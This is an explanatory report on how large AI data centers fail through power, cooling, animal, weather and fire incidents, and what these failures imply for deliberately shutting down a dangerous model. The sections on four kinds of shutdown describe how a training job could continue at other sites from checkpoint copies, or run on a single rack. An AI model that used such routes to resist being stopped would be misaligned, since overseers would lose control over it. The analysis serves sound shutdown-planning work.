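# Everyday physical failures of large AI data centers and what they imply for emergency shutdown

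## What keeps a large AI cluster running, and what would shutting it down mean?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the chips companies use to train and run AI models. The chips need uninterrupted electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so most of the other equipment on site supplies power or removes heat. When that equipment fails, the chips stop. The causes are often mundane, such as a squirrel in a substation, a heatwave, a failed pump, or a dip in grid voltage lasting a few thousandths of a second.

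On October 20, 2026, an underground cable failed outside a data center in Google's London cloud region. Batteries powered the site for a few minutes, but the backup generators never got the signal to start, and most services took about six hours to return, according to Google Cloud's incident report (2026). Several financial firms and public-sector websites also went down, as KSL reported in *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*.

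One bad cable stopped that site by accident. Could people stop a data center on purpose, for example because a model being trained there had turned out to be dangerous? The answer depends on how the equipment works and on what "stop" means.

### The size of the sites

The largest AI data center now running is the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic. As of November 2026, it could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The second-largest data center, Colossus 2, could supply about 946 megawatts, and the third, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, about 824. These figures exclude power for cooling. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements,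 and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so Colossus 2 could easily be larger than New Carlisle.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Operators can divide a large site among many users and jobs rather than devote it to a single job.

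### From the grid to the chip

A site of this size takes its power from the high-voltage transmission grid. Facilities that draw 100 megawatts or more need their own substation, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. Transformers there step the voltage down before switchgear distributes the power across the campus. A second utility line serves as backup, and the engineering firm HDR prefers two independent feeds for a 100-megawatt site. Both feeds still depend on the grid, so the second helps when a digger cuts one cable but much less when a disturbance reaches both lines. In July 2026, a voltage drop of 3 milliseconds tripped the breakers on both feeds of a data center in the Netherlands, according to Google Cloud's report on the outage (2026).

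The next component is the transfer switch, which moves a site from grid power to its own diesel generators and back. Generators need 10 to 60 seconds to reach full output, according to MEP Academy, a training site for building engineers. They can then run for hours on the fuel in their tanks, and for days if trucks bring more. The data center company Flexential lists 12 hours of fuel in its chart of site types. At well-protected sites, the engines themselves should not be the limit, because the industry standard quoted in Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) does not allow a cap on their consecutive running hours.

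Computers cannot run without power for even ten seconds, so a UPS (uninterruptible power supply), usually a bank of batteries, supplies it until the generators start. The batteries at the London site could last about five minutes, which is ample time for generators to start but very little for people to work out why they haven't. The staff there needed about an hour to bring in power from a standby utility line.

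Power distribution units after the UPS divide the supply among rows and racks of servers. Many servers have two power cords, each on its own path, and either path can power the server indefinitely if it can carry the full load. One row in the Dutch data center lost both paths because a breaker on the second path tripped from overload as the row switched to it.

When backup power works, a grid failure does not interrupt the computing. On July 22, 2026, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup supply after a fault on one transmission line. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes the event because so much load left the grid at once. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) treats such a switch as the expected behavior of a resilient site, but adds that "transfers to generators sometimes fail."

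Some AI sites do without most of these spares. At Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, the AI chips have no generators, UPS or second power cord, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). The site is large, with 636 megawatts of computing hardware according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026). Microsoft chose a location with a reliable grid connection and says the site can reach 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the usual cost of 99.9 percent, which allows almost nine hours. The on-site energy storage is meant to smooth the power swings caused by large training jobs, so the chips presumably stop if the grid fails for more than a moment.

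### From the chip to the outside air

In the Fairwater design, a closed loop of liquid carries heat away from the chips. The liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. Pumps push the warmed liquid out of the building to chillers, large refrigeration machines that pass the heat to the outside air, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips. A single rack of 72 chips gives off about 140 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as seventy electric kettles.

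Cooling systems usually have spare pumps and chillers. These can run for as long as they have power, so an electrical failure can stop them too. In August 2025 a UPS failed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and every chiller and water pump shut down with it. Staff then began turning off computers to limit the heat, according to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* slides (2025).

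Once the coolant stops flowing, only the liquid and the room can absorb the chips' heat. In the Dutch outage, a hall of ordinary cloud servers and storage reached 44°C about two hours after the pumps stopped. A modern AI rack would have far less time, because 140 kilowatts heats 100 liters of standing water by 20°C in about a minute. An operator may therefore have to switch the chips off even when the power supply is working.

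### What the spares are worth

Engineers describe redundancy, meaning spare equipment or supply paths, relative to N, the number of units a site needs to carry its load. A site that needs ten generators has N with ten, N+1 with eleven and 2N with twenty. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, sorts sites into four Tiers by their redundancy. The table combines the definitions in the Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* with a summary of the standard by the equipment maker Siemens.

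| Tier | Equipment | Main power paths | What can interrupt the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, basic capacity | N | One | Maintenance, or a failure of equipment or of the path |
| II, redundant components | N+1 | One | Maintenance, a failure of the path, some equipment failures |
| III, concurrently maintainable | N+1 | One active, one alternate | Unplanned equipment failure or operator error |
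| IV, fault tolerant | N after any failure | Two active at once | No single equipment or path failure |

In a Tier III site, staff can take any one component or path out of service for planned work while the computers keep running, but the site remains "exposed to an equipment failure or operator error." While a part is out for repair, its spare is already in use. The London site nominally had a full 2N supply, but when the cable failed, it was running on one feed while the other was out for repairs. Cooling is even less protected, since only Tier IV requires it to continue without interruption.

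A Tier also doesn't specify an availability percentage. Uptime Institute dropped its figures for expected downtime in 2009 because downtime depends so much on how people run a site (Uptime Institute, 2021). Sellers still quote such figures. Flexential, for example, gives 99.982 percent for Tier III, or a little over an hour and a half of downtime a year.

AI training sites vary in where they fall on this scale. Donnellan and colleagues report that some companies have built large sites quickly, using low-resilience designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, but that more recent evidence points toward Tier III. They also say that nobody yet understands well how often or why these sites fail.

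Spares also help less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose that each of two generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in ten thousand. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a faulty start signal, both fail about one time in nine hundred. That is some eleven times as often, and a third generator would barely help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent units at once. London had two generator controllers, one active and one on standby, but both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors. Another Google data center in London lost its cooling during the heatwave of July 2022. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* quotes the company as calling this a "simultaneous failure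 of multiple, redundant cooling systems."

### What a training run leaves behind

A cluster is a set of AI chips, at one site or several, networked to work together on one job. The most important job here is the training run, which produces a model by adjusting a set of numbers, the model's weights, a little at a time over weeks or months of computation.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the training cycle at Meta. Each group of chips processes its own batch of data and computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups add their gradients together, every chip applies the result to its share of the weights, and the next step begins. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

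In most large runs the chips go through these steps in lockstep, which engineers call synchronous training, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the company's technical chief for cloud computing, describes the other chips sitting idle. If a chip or server fails outright, the standard remedy is to restart the whole job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and anything else the run needs to resume. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure about every 18 minutes in a run with 100,000 chips, so restarting is routine.

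In an outage, a training run loses the steps since its last checkpoint and the time until the chips are running again. The months of training before that checkpoint are preserved, because the checkpoint is in storage that keeps its contents without power.

Storing the weights also takes far less hardware than training them. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with two trillion weights, or parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the model takes up four terabytes, which fits on one large disk. One of Microsoft's 72-chip racks has over 14 terabytes of memory, so it could hold the finished model and probably run it, even though training it took tens of thousands of chips.

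### Four kinds of shutdown

"Shutting down an AI system" can mean any of four things, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The narrowest kind of shutdown is stopping one job. An operator orders a halt, software carries it out, and the chips go idle or take up other work. Power and cooling stay on, and other users of the site notice nothing. Operators do this all the time, since every restart after a failure begins with it. It works only if the software executes the order, and it leaves every checkpoint in place.

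Stopping a site means all the computing there ends, whether because someone cuts the power, the cooling fails or staff switch the machines off. Cutting the power works whatever the software is doing. It also stops everyone else's work at that location, which in London included banking services, so the people in charge have a reason to hesitate. Nearly all the accidents in the public record stopped all or part of a site.

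A job can continue elsewhere after its site fails, though. When the London data center went offline, Google's data-processing service Dataflow automatically began sending new batch jobs to other locations within about a minute. A large training run is much harder to move because few places have enough chips, but companies are building links that would make it easier. Meta's cluster already spans several buildings. Microsoft connects its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta by dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together. In a synchronous run across both, losing Atlanta would at first stall Wisconsin too. The operator could then restart from a checkpoint on the remaining chips, but training would be slower.

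Stopping every site that could continue the job is therefore a larger task. It covers the sites that share the work now and any other data center, perhaps in another country or run by another company, that has a copy of the checkpoint, the training code and enough suitable chips. The number of such sites grows with the delay the operator will accept. It becomes very large if the concern is someone running the model rather than training it further, because one rack may be enough to run it.

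The last task is keeping them stopped. An accidental outage ends when staff repair the fault, and everyone involved wants that to happen soon. In London, power was back in the data halls 80 minutes after the batteries ran out, and Google had 99.5 percent of its virtual machines there working again the same day. A safety shutdown might have to last for months, against the wishes of an owner with billions of dollars in idle chips. Someone would have to control those chips, or every copy of the checkpoint, throughout.

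## How often do data centers fail, and how often are animals to blame?

About half of data center operators have had an outage in the past three years, and most of those outages were minor. Animals cause a large share of ordinary power cuts, but there are few documented cases of an animal stopping a data center, and apparently none at an AI training site. This evidence comes from surveys and press reports, which miss many incidents, especially at training sites.

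### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, the company behind the Tiers, also surveys data center operators about their failures. For their outage analysis of May 2026, Donnellan and colleagues mainly used two surveys and a database. The institute's annual survey from the second quarter of 2025 covered more than 800 operators, and a resilience survey from February and March 2026 covered more than 450 operators and 500 vendors. The database lists outages that became public through the press, social media or company statements, and it gained 122 entries in 2025. They rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor" and that of their surveys as "fair/good". They trust the confidential incident reports from the institute's members more, but leave them out because most describe near misses.

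In Uptime Institute's *Global Annual Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), 50 percent of operators said their organization had had an "impactful" outage in the past three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. The share was 47 percent in the next annual survey, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). An "impactful" outage can still be minor, because respondents rate their worst outage on a scale that starts at "negligible". In the 2025 survey, only 28 percent of those who had an outage rated it significant, serious or severe. About one in ten chose serious or severe, the categories that involve real financial losses and possibly danger to people.

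A yearly rate is easier to work with than a three-year share. If an organization has the same chance *p* each year of at least one outage, and the years are independent, its chance of going three years without an outage is (1 − *p*)³. Setting that to 0.5 gives a *p* of about 0.21, or 21 percent a year. The table applies the same formula to the more serious outages in the 2025 survey.

| Worst outage in three years | Share of organizations | Implied chance per year |
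|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 21% |
| Significant, serious or severe | 14% | 5% |
| Serious or severe | 5% | 1.7% |

The formula gives a yearly chance of any outage of 36 percent for the 2020 survey and 19 percent for the 2026 survey. It probably understates these rates, because some organizations are more prone to failure than others. If the same ones fail repeatedly, more than 21 percent have an outage in a typical year.

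It is also unclear whether these rates are per organization or per site. The survey question refers to "your organization", but Uptime Institute's summary applies the same 50 percent to the data center each respondent works in or knows best. If respondents answered for a single site, 21 percent is a fair estimate per site. If they answered for the whole organization, which may run one data center or a hundred, 21 percent is too high by an unknown amount. For example, if a company with ten similar sites has a 50 percent chance of an outage somewhere in three years, each site has only about a 2 percent chance per year.

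The decline since 2020 is too large to be sampling noise, but the latest drop, from 50 to 47 percent, could easily be due to chance, since each survey had a little over 700 answers. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the long decline to investment in spare equipment, monitoring and better procedures. They add that larger, newer and better-run data centers make up more of the sample each year, so the average could improve even if no existing site became more reliable.

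### Power failures and human mistakes

Power is the most common cause of data center outages. In the 2025 survey, 45 percent of 96 respondents blamed it for their most recent impactful outage, and in 2026, 56 percent of 85 respondents did. Donnellan and colleagues think the 45 percent was unusually low, because power had accounted for more than half of such outages since 2023. With samples this small, the difference between the two years could be entirely due to chance.

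In the resilience survey, 129 respondents named up to three of the most common root causes of their power-related outages. The top answers were UPS failures (39 percent), transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent). The institute doesn't count the grid as a cause because it assumes that a resilient data center has its own supply. If a squirrel shorts out the utility line and the generators then fail to start, the outage would count as a generator failure.

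Human error overlaps with these other causes. In the resilience survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said it had contributed at least a little to their outages. Donnellan and colleagues treat it as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because the two are hard to separate. When a maintenance mistake stops a generator from starting, operators usually report a power problem. The most common human error was failing to follow the established procedure. In late 2025, for example, a procedural error during cooling maintenance led to an 11-hour outage that disrupted financial markets.

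Spare equipment gives limited protection against such mistakes. In the 2026 survey, 44 percent of operators said they most often install a full duplicate set of power equipment (2N), and another 40 percent said they have at least one spare unit (N+1). Yet 89 percent of those who had an impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. That number is probably inflated, since people can nearly always find something in hindsight that a manager could have done. Still, it is relevant to emergency shutdown, which also depends on staff following a procedure, and probably one they have rarely practiced.

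In the public database, 55 percent of outages ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row, partly because damaged undersea and land cables take a long time to repair. Owners have a financial reason to restore service quickly. Among operators in the 2026 survey who had a significant or worse outage, 71 percent put the cost of their most damaging one at $100,000 or more.

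### Why the number of incidents can rise anyway

Public incident counts have risen while the survey rates have fallen. The Energy Incident Register, a database of accidents and attacks at energy sites and data centers, lists 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024 and 20 in 2025. It had 19 for 2026 by mid-October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). Of the 93 incidents then on the list, dating back to 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. UPS systems and battery rooms were involved in 22, and backup generators in 15.

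Both trends can hold at once because more data centers are being built. Suppose a thousand data centers each have a 20 percent chance of an outage in a given year, or about 200 outages in total. If the chance falls to 15 percent while the number of sites doubles, there are about 300, so newspapers have 50 percent more outages to report even though each site is more reliable. Major fires have gradually become more frequent. Donnellan and colleagues see lithium-ion batteries as a clear contributing factor, but think the rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the rise.

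Construction can't explain all of the jump from 8 to 20, though, because the number of data centers didn't grow two and a half times in one year. Chance may have contributed. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, at least 20 of the 28 incidents would fall in the second year about one time in fifty. The register and the surveys also measure different things. Most outages in the surveys are small and never reach the press, while the register covers fires and power failures that do.

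A typical entry in the Energy Incident Register, *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), rests on a press report and is labeled "provisional", which means that software will recheck it as more sources appear. Recent incidents are easier to find through press reports than old ones. By the time ServerNews wrote about the 93 incidents, the list had grown to 174, and only 3 of the 81 additions dated from 2024 or later.

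With those additions, the average for 2010 to 2023 rises from about 3 incidents a year to about 9, so the 8 incidents of 2024 now look ordinary. The average since the start of 2024 is about 18 a year, roughly double the earlier rate, whereas the first version of the list implied a fivefold increase. Some entries in the longer list aren't accidents. One is a drone strike on a data center in Vladimir, Russia, belonging to the internet company Yandex, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

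The failure rate per site is more useful for judging how fragile a particular AI site is, but nobody has published one for AI training sites.

### The gap at AI training sites

Donnellan and colleagues call failures at large AI data centers "not yet well understood" and don't yet cover these sites in detail, because most have only recently started operating. The surveys mainly describe data centers with lower-power racks. The most common rack in them draws 4 to 5 kilowatts, compared with about 140 for the AI racks at Microsoft's Fairwater site, and only 24 percent of respondents in 2026 had any rack of 30 kilowatts or more.

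In the 2025 survey, 11 percent of 339 respondents said an outage had affected their AI training or inference (running a finished model). That doesn't give a failure rate for AI sites either, because the question covered organizations of every kind, and a company training a small model on a few servers counts the same as one with a huge cluster.

A more basic problem is that the public database includes only failures that users notice. Millions of people may notice within minutes when a cloud region goes down, but if a training run stalls for a day, its owner loses a day of computing and outsiders may never hear of it. A lack of reported outages at training sites is therefore weak evidence that they are reliable.

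Large AI training sites might turn out to be less reliable than ordinary data centers. Donnellan and colleagues point to their scale and heavy power use, and to a global shortage of equipment. Some owners across the industry have bought second-hand parts or parts from suppliers with no record in data centers, and the analysts believe this has already contributed to several failures. But training sites are new, and the newer sites in the surveys seem to do better than the old ones.

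### How an animal cuts the power

The surveys don't count grid failures as a cause, so we can't tell from them how often animals are to blame. The evidence on animals comes from utilities and from people who collect news reports.

Most overhead power lines are bare metal, and air and ceramic, glass or plastic insulators keep the current from reaching the ground. On a transformer at the top of a pole, the gap between a live terminal and the grounded metal case may be no longer than a squirrel. In *Squirrel Power!* (Mooallem, 2013), an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute explains that a squirrel touching both completes a circuit, and current arcs across. A bird on a single wire is safe because it touches nothing else, but a large bird can bridge two wires with its wings, and a snake can stretch across an insulator. Mooallem also mentions reports from Oklahoma of great horned owls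 dropping snakes onto utility poles.

The current through such a short circuit is far above normal, so the nearest upstream fuse or circuit breaker opens within a fraction of a second. This disconnects the lines beyond that point and leaves the rest of the grid running. Many breakers then close again automatically. If the animal has fallen clear, the power comes back and customers see only a flicker. If the animal is stuck on the equipment, the fault returns, and the power stays off until a crew removes the body and replaces anything that burned.

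An animal in a substation can cut power to thousands of people, while one on a neighborhood pole may affect a few dozen. In October 2025 a squirrel in the main substation of Grand Island, Nebraska, cut power to about 5,000 customers, and electricians restored it five minutes after finding the animal, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Squirrels are the leading cause of power outages in the Midwest* (2025). The Fairhope Times' *Squirrel Caused Weekend Electrical Blackout* (2026) reported that a squirrel on a pole in Fairhope, Alabama, blacked out the surrounding neighborhoods for about two hours in November 2026.

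The consequences occasionally spread beyond the grid. Mooallem describes a squirrel that chewed into high-voltage lines near a water-treatment plant in Tampa, Florida, after which residents had to boil their water for 37 hours.

### How many outages animals cause

Mooallem reports that some US utilities have attributed 7 to 20 percent of their outages to wild animals. Squirrels are the third leading cause of sustained outages nationwide, according to a 2023 American Public Power Association report cited by Nebraska Public Media. They are the leading cause only in the Midwest, at 19.2 percent.

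Squirrels account for a smaller share of outage time than of outages. In Grand Island they caused 28 percent of the 263 outages in 2024 but about 11 percent of the total outage time. The average squirrel outage therefore added about a third as much outage time as the average outage from other causes. Birds caused 39 percent of the outage time. Squirrels and birds together caused half of the outage time, and their true share may be higher because the utility never found the cause of about a quarter of its outages.

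Utilities could prevent many of these faults with plastic covers on wires and terminals. The two Nebraska utilities in the report mostly add covers after an animal has caused an outage, because covering the whole network at once would cost too much.

The best-known tally of animal outages is CyberSquirrel1. Cris Thomas, a security researcher known as Space Rogue, started it in 2013 in response to warnings that hackers would soon bring down power grids. At an early stage the project had logged 879 outages caused by squirrels, 434 by birds and 83 by snakes, according to the trade publication DCD. Jellyfish caused 12, mostly by getting into power plants' water supply. Over the same period the project counted just three attacks on physical infrastructure that it could clearly attribute to people.

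These numbers are useful as a list of cases but not as a rate. The project relied on public reports, and an outage caused by a squirrel is more newsworthy than one caused by a corroded connector. The effort put into collecting reports also varied from year to year. Space Rogue (2021) says in *Cyber Squirrel 1* that collection wasn't formal until about 2015, that 2017 is the most complete year, and that the data are incomplete from 2018 on. The yearly counts therefore can't show whether animal outages are becoming more common. Nobody has a reliable national total for the United States either. The engineer in Mooallem's essay says that compiling one would require going through every local utility's paperwork.

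The comparison with human attackers needs even more care, because how often animals and attackers have caused outages is weak evidence of how much damage a capable attacker could do. Space Rogue makes a better argument in the notes to the data: "Causing a power outage and keeping the power out are two different things." The same distinction applies to stopping an AI training run and keeping it stopped.

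### Animals at data centers

The most famous case of an animal stopping an important computer system is from 1987, when a squirrel shut down Nasdaq, the electronic US stock market, for 82 minutes. Another squirrel shut it down in 1994. Mooallem reports both outages and quotes a brokerage president who complained about the second one to *The Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which supports that date.

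Modern examples are harder to find. Even DCD's article on CyberSquirrel1, which calls squirrels "data center enemy number one", doesn't name a data center that a squirrel has stopped. Some cases have surely gone unreported or been recorded as UPS or generator failures. But there are also good reasons to expect few such cases at large sites.

Backup power is the main protection against animal faults. These faults usually cause a flicker or a short local outage, so they stop a well-protected data center only if the backup fails too. The largest sites also connect to the grid at high voltage, where the gaps between live and grounded metal are generally around a meter or more. That is too wide for a squirrel, although large birds and snakes can sometimes bridge them. Squirrels are therefore probably less of a threat to the giant AI sites in Indiana and Wisconsin than to the houses nearby.

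This protection is limited on the low-voltage side of a site's substation, where the gaps can be small enough for a squirrel to bridge unless the operator has covered or enclosed the equipment. At Fairwater near Atlanta, where the AI chips have neither a UPS nor generators, an animal that causes a short circuit could plausibly interrupt a training run. There is no public report of this happening there or at any other AI training site.

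## What happens when heat, storms, cooling faults or fire hit a data center?

A data center that loses its cooling must soon stop running. A hall of ordinary servers can last an hour or two, but a modern AI rack has about a minute and possibly only seconds. Operators usually restore cooling within hours, but recovery from a fire can take much longer. After a battery fire in September 2025, South Korea's government took 95 days to restore all the computer systems it lost, and some of the data was permanently lost.

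### How fast a rack overheats

Take a rack that gives off 130 kilowatts of heat, slightly less than the racks at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Suppose the cooling system stops removing this heat, and all of it goes into 50 kilograms of water in the rack and the pipes around it. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so the water warms by

130,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.62°C per second.

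If the chips can tolerate water 30°C warmer than usual, the pumps can be without power for about 48 seconds before the chips overheat. Backup generators can take longer than that to reach full output, so pumps without batteries might restart too late.

The 50 kilograms and the 30°C are assumptions, and the estimate ignores the metal in the rack and pipes, which absorbs some heat and gives the chips more time. It also ignores what happens if the pumps fail: the water stands still, and only the water right next to the chips can absorb much of their heat. With 2 kilograms of water instead of 50, the margin shrinks to about two seconds, or perhaps several if we include the surrounding metal. The chips have the most time if the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, because all the water in the building's loop then absorbs the heat.

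A tank of cold water would help, but it would have to be very large. The tank would need to hold about 1,400 tonnes of water, more than half an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb the heat of a 100-megawatt site for ten minutes while warming by 10°C. A gigawatt site would need ten times as much.

Chips also have two built-in protections against heat. When a chip's temperature sensors pass a first limit, it throttles, meaning it lowers its clock speed and usually its voltage. Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching its transistors, and that power is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. Lowering the clock speed by 20 percent and the voltage by 10 percent therefore cuts switching power by about 35 percent (0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65).

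Throttling works well when the cooling is weak but still running, because the chips produce less heat and the job continues at a lower speed. With no cooling at all, throttling adds only a little time, extending the 48 seconds in the example above to about 75.

If the temperature keeps rising and the chip reaches a second limit, a protective circuit shuts it off, even if the training software has frozen.

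Operators often set their own software to act earlier, based on the temperature of the room or the coolant. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in June 2021, the chilled water failed at around 11 a.m., and monitoring software began turning off computers at around 1 p.m. (Latif 2021, *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21*). Staff restored the water circulation by about 2:30. The computers could run for about two hours without chilled water because ordinary racks give off far less heat than AI racks, and the room's air, steel and concrete absorb much of that heat.

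### Four cooling failures

On Thanksgiving evening in 2025, CME Group, the world's largest derivatives exchange, halted trading because its data center in Aurora, Illinois, near Chicago, had overheated. The temperature inside had passed 38°C, though it was freezing outside, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

The trouble started when staff prepared for cold weather. Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water, and staff drain them before a frost to prevent ice damage. CyrusOne, which owns the data center, said that its staff and contractors had not followed the standard draining procedure, and that this overloaded the cooling system (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

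The site had "N+2" cooling, meaning two spare units, according to *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025). Spare units are little help against a mistake that affects the whole cooling system. CME said the first repair attempts made things worse and caused several chillers to fail. The site was about twenty years old and lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the mistake, according to a Bloomberg article in Carrier Management (2025).

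Trading in everything from gold to interest rates stopped for about 10 hours according to Doherty and colleagues, or 11 according to Donnellan and colleagues. The site never lost power. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at reduced capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment.

CME could have moved trading to a backup data center near New York, but chose not to because it expected a short outage. CyrusOne first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m., according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), and CME announced the halt at 8:41 that evening.

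**The Netherlands, July 2026.** The voltage drop that tripped both feeds of the Dutch data center came at 1:24 a.m. local time, so daytime heat did not cause it. The chillers kept power, but their controller, which apparently had no working battery backup, went offline and never signaled the water pumps to restart. Without flowing water, the chillers shut down. The site's second cooling system was unavailable because of construction work. According to Google Cloud, staff got the water moving by switching the pumps to manual control, and later connected a portable UPS to the controllers.

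The table shows how the failure unfolded.

| Time since the voltage drop | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | Alerts report network switches above 60°C |
| 45 minutes | Customers of the VMware service start losing their connections |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | Six storage clusters have shut down automatically |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44°C, above the limit for safe operation |
| 2 hours 36 minutes | Engineers start shutting down the VMware service's servers and network devices |
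| 3 hours 31 minutes | All the devices they can still reach are off |
| 4 hours 41 minutes | The cooling has fully recovered |
| 15 hours 10 minutes | The last affected service is back |

Google officially puts the outage at 14 hours 55 minutes, counted from the first effect on customers. More than ten of those hours came after the cooling had recovered. Engineers had to restart the network before the servers, and a technician had to visit the site to revive the console servers, which give engineers remote access to the other machines. Only 20 customers of the VMware service and 9 of a second service lost their systems.

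The shutdown was also slow. Engineers needed almost an hour to turn off the VMware equipment, and they could turn off only the devices that still responded over the network. Google is now working on a better automatic trigger for fast-moving failures.

On July 19, 2022, London reached 39°C, and a building that housed part of Google's London cloud region lost both its main and backup cooling. Google noticed the problem at around 2:20 p.m. and eventually switched off servers there, according to Behr's *Google Report Sheds Light on UK Data Centre Heatwave Outage*. ITPro reported that Google did this to avoid damage and a longer outage. Only part of one zone lost capacity, and a small group of customers lost virtual machines. Google's status notice lasted about four hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2022). The whole episode was longer, because the notice began at 4:10 p.m.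 London time, after Google had noticed the problem.

Google's report doesn't explain why the spares failed, but heat is a plausible common cause. A chiller can release heat outdoors only if its refrigerant is hotter than the outside air. On a very hot day, the refrigerant's pressure rises, the chiller removes less heat, and a safety switch may stop it. Spare chillers on the same roof are exposed to the same hot air. When one stops, the others have to remove more heat.

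Extreme cold can also disable several chillers at once. A data center in Chicago lost six in January 2024, when the temperature was about −22°C, according to *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating* (2024), a discussion on a mailing list for network operators. The company's two other data centers in the same building had no such failures because, according to its outage notice, one had no chillers and the other had water-cooled chillers indoors, where the cold couldn't reach them.

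One participant, Bill Herrin, suggested that refrigerant can turn to liquid too early in extreme cold and damage the equipment. Others were less sure, since Chicago had been that cold many times before. The company hasn't publicly confirmed a cause, and the repair time isn't public.

### The battery fire in South Korea

The most destructive recent case began during work to move batteries at a data center in Daejeon run by South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for the central government. The center had a separate battery room in the basement when it opened in 2005, but from 2012 it kept batteries in the server rooms. After a fire at a private data center in 2022, the agency decided to move its lithium-ion batteries back to the basement to make the center safer.

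At about 8:15 p.m. on September 26, 2025, a battery caught fire during this move. Government auditors said the contractors had subcontracted the work to firms without the required registration. Workers took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends, Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reported. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. Five months earlier, an official at the center had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

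Lithium-ion batteries are dangerous because a hot cell can keep heating itself, a process called thermal runaway. A short circuit or physical damage heats the cell until the materials inside it react. These reactions release more heat, which speeds them up, and the cell eventually releases flammable gas and may catch fire. The heat can then set off neighboring cells and spread the fire from rack to rack. The fire in Daejeon destroyed 384 battery packs, according to Tom's Hardware.

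Such fires are also hard to put out. Many server rooms use a gas that smothers flames without wetting the equipment, but burning lithium-ion cells produce their own oxygen, and the gas does little to cool them. The gas system in Daejeon went off and had no effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Water cools the cells much better, but the agency asked firefighters to limit its use to protect the computers. The fire lasted almost 22 hours, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by 'digital Pearl Harbor'*, and the room where it started burned out completely.

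Staff did not finish shutting down the systems until about ten hours after the fire started. They cut power to the burning room at 11:02 p.m., almost three hours into the fire, and shut down the remaining systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national committee on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회). The agency's own fire manual called for cutting power to the computer room before firefighters arrived, and the auditors criticized the agency for failing to do so. Firefighters also had trouble getting the building's plans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025).

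### Why recovery took 95 days

The fire destroyed 96 systems, but all 709 at the center stopped. Most of the others were undamaged, yet staff couldn't start bringing them back until the evening of September 28, after repairing the air conditioning on the lower floors and restarting the network equipment.

The rest of the fifth floor took much longer. Workers finished removing the dust from a neighboring server room on October 5, but the room had no power until October 11. They finished cleaning eight storage units in another room on October 17. Four days later, the government approved 152 billion won in emergency funds, most of it for new computer equipment. By November 14, staff had restored 693 systems in Daejeon. They moved the last 16 to a center in Daegu and finished there on December 30.

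Standby computers elsewhere would have made recovery much faster. Only 28 of the 647 systems then on the agency's list had a standby server at another site, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The agency also had no plan for which systems to restore first. The auditors found that 12 of the 58 most urgent systems were down for more than three weeks.

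Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, an online storage service for government officials, which held 858 terabytes of files. The government concluded that it could not recover the files, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

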